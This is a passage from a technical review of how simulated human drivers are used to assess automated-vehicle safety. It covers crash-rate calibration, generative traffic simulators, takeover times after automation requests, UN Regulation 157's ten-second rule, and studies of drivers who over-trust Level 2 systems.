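The most direct check on P is to run the simulation without the automated vehicle and count the simulated drivers' crashes. In the simulated Mcity, Liu and colleagues counted 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor, where Mcity is.

They got there by tuning. At every step, each simulated car has a small probability of neglecting one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Research on crash causes provided the starting point: 41 per cent of crashes came from failures to recognise a hazard, 33 per cent from bad decisions, 11 per cent from poor execution and 7 per cent from sleep. The program then scales the probability of each error to bring the simulated crashes closer to the real ones:

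predicted frequency of crash type k = sum of A(k, i) × I(i) over all errors i

A(k, i) is how much error i contributes to crash type k, and I(i) is the factor by which the program changes the probability of that error. The program searches for the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that give the smallest total difference from the real frequencies. It then simulates the traffic again and repeats the process.

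Because Liu and colleagues tuned the errors to real crash statistics, the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked. Quite different simulated drivers could produce the same overall crash rate. Suppose that 1 per cent of following drivers respond after 2 seconds in one simulator and after 4 seconds in another, while everybody else responds quickly. In the earlier example, with the vehicle ahead braking at 8 metres per second squared, all these late drivers crash, so both simulators have the same crash rate. If the automated vehicle brakes at 4 instead, the drivers who take 2 seconds all stop in time and those who take 4 seconds all crash, so the two simulators would lead to opposite conclusions about whether gentler braking helps.

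Data on ordinary driving could help tell such simulators apart, but Liu and colleagues had none to compare with their simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times. The crash rates are also only roughly comparable, because one covers a whole state's roads and the other a small urban network, and many minor crashes go unreported.

Even a fivefold error in the simulated drivers would not change the conclusion that Autoware is less safe than human drivers, because it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as they do. For a vehicle about as safe as a person, the same error could determine whether it appears better or worse than the drivers it replaces.

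Chen and colleagues used heavy-tailed prediction errors to bring simulated crash rates on German motorways close to real ones. About 80 per cent of their simulated crashes were rear-end, in line with recordings of real driving. Simulated automated vehicles also crashed less often than simulated human drivers, as large studies of real vehicles have found. These two comparisons test a model better than a tuned total crash rate does.

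Several newer generators do not aim for realistic crash rates. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares nuCrash, a set of generated scenarios, with nuScenes, a set of ordinary driving recordings, and with the output of SimEngine, a rival program. Collisions are much more common in nuCrash than in nuScenes, by design, while SimEngine produces mostly near-crashes and few collisions. A set like nuCrash is useful for finding out which crashes a vehicle can avoid, but its crash rate does not indicate how often crashes happen on real roads.

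*RADE* (2025) lets the user choose how risky the simulated traffic should be. It generates the traffic with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into plausible traffic. In one experiment at a roundabout, the average crash rate rose from 7.3 per cent at the lowest risk setting to 88.9 per cent at the highest. Very close encounters, in which one vehicle reached a spot less than 0.4 seconds after another had left it, became about three times as common. The experiment also tripled the amount of traffic between the lowest and highest settings, so the risk setting was not the only cause. Matching a setting to a real road would also require comparing the simulated traffic with traffic on that road.

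Much larger generative simulators, such as Wayve's GAIA models and Nvidia's Cosmos, produce artificial camera footage of whole driving scenes. Developers can use them to test whether a vehicle recognises things its cameras have seldom seen, but their realism is mostly visual. Footage can look equally real whether or not the car behind brakes in time, and developers need to know how often each happens to estimate a crash rate. These models learn from recorded driving, so they probably share the smaller simulators' shortage of emergencies. If developers add emergencies to the training data, they have to work out how common those emergencies are on real roads before they can turn the results into a crash rate.

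## Human drivers who must take over from automation

In a partly automated car, the person in the driver's seat may have to respond to an emergency after doing very little for a long time. Their task depends on whether the system warns them.

| Situation | What the driver has to do | Which SAE levels rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested takeover | Respond when the system issues a request | Level 3 |
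| Silent failure | Notice, without a warning, that the system is not coping | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Unrequested intervention | Nothing, but the driver takes control anyway | None, though it can happen at any level if the car has driving controls |

A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering and a Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must watch the road with either. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the system requests a takeover. A silent failure can be a missing action, such as not braking for an obstacle, or a wrong one. For example, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes simulator tests in which the car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend or braked for no reason.

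### How long drivers take to respond to a request

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the main meta-analysis of takeover times. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers.

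Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, on average. Drivers took over about a second sooner the second time they had to do it. In the few experiments that compared types of request, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual signal.

A rough estimate of the spread between drivers is possible from one detail of the method. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, that ratio determines the spread, σ, on the log scale:

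mean ÷ median = e^(σ² ÷ 2)

This gives a σ of about 0.48. The next table applies it to the overall mean and to the mean for a harder case. In that case, a driver in traffic is looking at a handheld device and has 8 to 15 seconds to respond to an audible request. The mean for that case is 4.2 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model.

| Time since the request | Not yet taken over, mean of 2.7 s | Not yet taken over, mean of 4.2 s |
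|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 41% | 74% |
| 5 s | 7% | 27% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 9% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 2% |

A warning as long as the overall mean takeover time would be too short for four in ten drivers, and for three in four of those holding a device in traffic. The true shares are probably higher, because in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people took part in more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

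Individual times can vary greatly when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over during normal motorway driving at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers with a secondary task were slower and varied more. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even drivers who expected another request could be very slow. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range instead of the average.

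But a driver who took 25.7 seconds to take over may not have needed that long. In another experiment in the meta-analysis, people given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors, adjust their seat and finish what they are doing. Times from relaxed handovers therefore overstate how long people need in an emergency, and planning comfortable handovers around emergency times would give drivers too little time. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports a similar warning from Eriksson and Stanton about using data from critical situations to plan routine handovers.

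### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 uses reference driver models to set a standard for the system's own driving. It also requires that, after asking the driver to take over, the system normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car on its own. It may start sooner if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Ten seconds is more than three times the mean in the meta-analysis. By the estimate above, between one driver in 500 and one in 50 would still not have responded. The car then slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops, whereas in most takeover experiments a driver who does not respond within the time limit has a collision.

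This protects the occupants from the original problem but creates a hazard for the traffic behind. In the earlier example of two vehicles at 72 km/h with a two-second gap, if the front vehicle stopped at that rate and the following driver took three seconds to brake, the following vehicle would hit it at about 23 km/h.

A 10-second warning is also impossible for many sudden hazards. At 130 km/h, the highest speed Regulation 157 allows, a car covers 361 metres in that time, so the system would have to recognise an obstacle from at least that far away. The regulation therefore requires the system itself to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent. The driver is a backup for situations the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, and the warning time suits that role fairly well.

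### When the system fails without warning

At Levels 1 and 2 the driver gets no such notice. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied failures of adaptive cruise control. In a moving simulator in Gothenburg, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h. They drove first with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed and never brakes, as a stand-in for manual driving, and then with adaptive cruise control.

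The van braked six times on each drive, at between 2.5 and 4.5 metres per second squared. On the second drive, the adaptive system did not respond the third and sixth times. A barrier and a single lane discouraged drivers from steering round the van. Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control. In both cases, they braked sooner when the van braked harder. They were quicker at the second failure than at the first, presumably because they no longer fully trusted the system.

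Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared two explanations for the delay, both of them versions of the evidence accumulation model. In the looming prediction model, drivers expect the amount of looming that a working system would allow, and only the excess counts as evidence. Leaving out noise and other cues:

dA = k × (1 ÷ TTC seen − 1 ÷ TTC expected) × dt

In the lower gain model, drivers expect no looming but are less alert, so k, their sensitivity, is smaller.

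The effects of expecting some of the looming and of having a lower k can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier invented conflict with an initial TTC of 8 seconds, the driver braked after 2.1 seconds. If the driver expects half of the looming, or if k is halved, the driver brakes after 3.6 seconds in both cases.

With its settings from the first drive unchanged, the looming prediction model reproduced the average delay on the second drive. The lower gain model needed k reduced from 4.8 to 1.6. With that change, it matched the whole distribution of delays better than the looming prediction model did, and a standard statistical comparison (AIC) favoured it by roughly 20 to 1, even after a penalty for the extra setting. However, it predicted a clearly shorter delay when the van braked harder, and the data gave no good evidence of that. Both models produced too little variation between drivers.

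In a questionnaire, 27 of the 49 participants said they had noticed the failure because the system did not brake as they expected. Another 12 said they had noticed that the van was too close, and nine said they had noticed no failure. These answers support the expectation model, though people may not know what prompted them to brake. The delay is probably longer on real roads than in the experiment, where everybody had already braked for the van several times on the first drive.

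Another simulator study found no significant effect of omitting the warning. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, had 64 people ride in a line of three vehicles, one second apart, at 65 mph (105 km/h). Half received an audible and visual request to take over when a stalled car appeared or the vehicle ahead braked, and half received no warning. The median takeover was later without a warning in every condition, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

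The researchers told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate, and therefore call this a best case for silent failures. They also excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash, which removes some of the drivers who matter most for safety. An evidence accumulation model fitted the remaining takeover times better than a lognormal curve did, but with the crashes missing, this is little evidence about the slowest drivers.

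*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that simulator drivers reacted later to ordinary hazards too, and with less time to collision, when they did not have to hold the wheel than when they drove themselves.

### Switching off the system and avoiding the crash

Takeover time measures when a driver takes control, which may not be when the driver starts to deal with the hazard. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming back into the loop*, measured both in a Leeds simulator. They divided 75 drivers into five groups and varied what each group could see while the car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). After 100 seconds the full view returned, and an alert prompted the driver to check the road and take over if necessary. Three seconds later, in two of the six events, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s². Drivers who did nothing for the next three seconds would hit it.

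| During automation | Average time to switch off the system | Average time to start avoiding the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Full view, repeating spoken digits | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Road visible through light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Road hidden, answering quiz questions | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Road hidden, no task | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

After the full view returned, drivers who had seen less took longer to take control than the others, but they started to brake or steer away from the car about as quickly. When drivers braked or steered depended mainly on how the danger developed, as in manual driving.

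All 16 collisions among the cases analysed happened the first time the car ahead braked. In each one, the driver only braked, and started when the time to collision was already below about 3.3 seconds. Some drivers who reacted just as late avoided a collision by steering. Louw and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for early avoidance instead of a quick takeover. This makes sense, since a driver who takes the wheel quickly without understanding the situation gains very little.

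This does not show that looking away is harmless. Everyone had three seconds to look at the road before the car ahead braked, and in earlier work with the same set-up, differences in where drivers looked disappeared within two seconds. The result could have been different if the hazard had already begun when the view returned. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a second.

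McDonald and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may need up to 40 seconds after taking over to return to normal vehicle control. A simulation that assumes normal control from the moment of takeover will therefore be too optimistic.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed in more detail the responses of the 76 drivers in two of those experiments. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo behaved like a very reliable Level 2 system, though a person in the back seat was helping to control it.

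The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. The researchers had told participants that objects in the lane were one of the system's limits and that they had to step in when necessary.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed had no hands on the wheel at impact, and about half never started to steer.

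Requiring people to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but holding the wheel did not guarantee a response. Drivers in both groups typically showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, which had been briefly visible earlier, but did not steer until about a second and a half before reaching it.

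The proposed explanation is that these drivers expected the car to act. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) sets out the underlying theory, predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and that people act when the prediction is wrong. A driver who expects the car to steer round an obstacle also expects the obstacle to appear to grow for a while, so this does not at first alert them to a problem.

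There is fairly strong evidence linking drivers' trust in the automation to crashes. After the test, 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. All 21 reported high trust that it would, and none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. High-trust drivers began to steer about 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

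However, the researchers asked about trust only afterwards, when drivers who had crashed may have been looking for a reason. Another 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object, so expectation cannot be the whole explanation. Hindsight could not have affected where drivers looked before the emergency. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had spent relatively little of the preceding half-hour looking ahead, which suggests that they had already stopped supervising closely.

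The artificial setting may have contributed too, since people on a test track with an experimenter in the car may reasonably assume that somebody will prevent an accident. But investigators of real crashes involving Level 2 systems have also named over-reliance on the system as a contributing factor, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

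A driver who is waiting for the car to act would look much like one who has frozen, and both could hit an object while looking at it. The difference matters to designers because a clear message that the car will not act should help the driver who is waiting but might not help the one who has frozen.

### Drivers who intervene when they need not

Drivers can also take control from a system that is already dealing with the hazard. *Do you trust me?* (2023) describes a track test in Virginia with 36 people in a car that imitated Level 3 automation, again with a driver in the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, the car came upon a cardboard box at 45 mph (72 km/h) and either braked or swerved at about 0.3 g. Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the wheel or the brake, and only two took control, both safely.

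Earlier simulator studies found much higher rates of intervention. In one, between 16 and 26 per cent of drivers intervened when a car cut in and the system braked hard. In another, more than half intervened when the system was bringing the car to a safe state on its own. The Virginia manoeuvre was gentler and began earlier, and participants knew that someone behind them could control the car. The Virginia study had only 34 participants, so the true rate in its conditions could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent.

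These interventions matter because a driver can cause a crash that the system would have avoided. In simulator studies that required drivers to take over while the system was braking or changing lanes in a critical situation, some drivers braked too hard, left the lane or hit the obstacle. A simulation that keeps the automated system in control until it requests a takeover will miss such crashes.

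### What designers can do about slow drivers

The simplest remedy is to give drivers more notice. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers with a longer time budget took control 1.35 seconds later on average, but they used the time to prepare. Liang and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that longer budgets improve how well people take over. A long average takeover time may therefore reflect a well-planned handover, and a designer who simply tries to shorten it could make the system less safe.

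Designers can also speed up the slowest takeovers. Requests should include a sound or a vibration, and films and games should play on a fixed screen instead of a handheld phone. A camera can detect when the driver's eyes have closed, so that the system can issue a request earlier or stop the car. Having closed eyes added about 1.2 seconds to takeover times in the few experiments that tested this. Regulation 157 already requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond.

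Monitoring is weaker protection against misplaced trust. In the test-track experiments, reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. A camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether the driver thinks the car will act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a system must either not depend on the driver or make sure the driver understands when to act. Level 3 systems do not depend on the driver in sudden emergencies, but only if they detect the hazard.

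Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how much notice the slowest drivers need. The experiments described here date from 2017 to 2023 and relied on simulators or on cars that a person in the back seat helped to drive. None followed people who had used the same system every day for months. Such drivers would know better how it behaves, but if it had never failed, they would also have more reason to assume it would brake.
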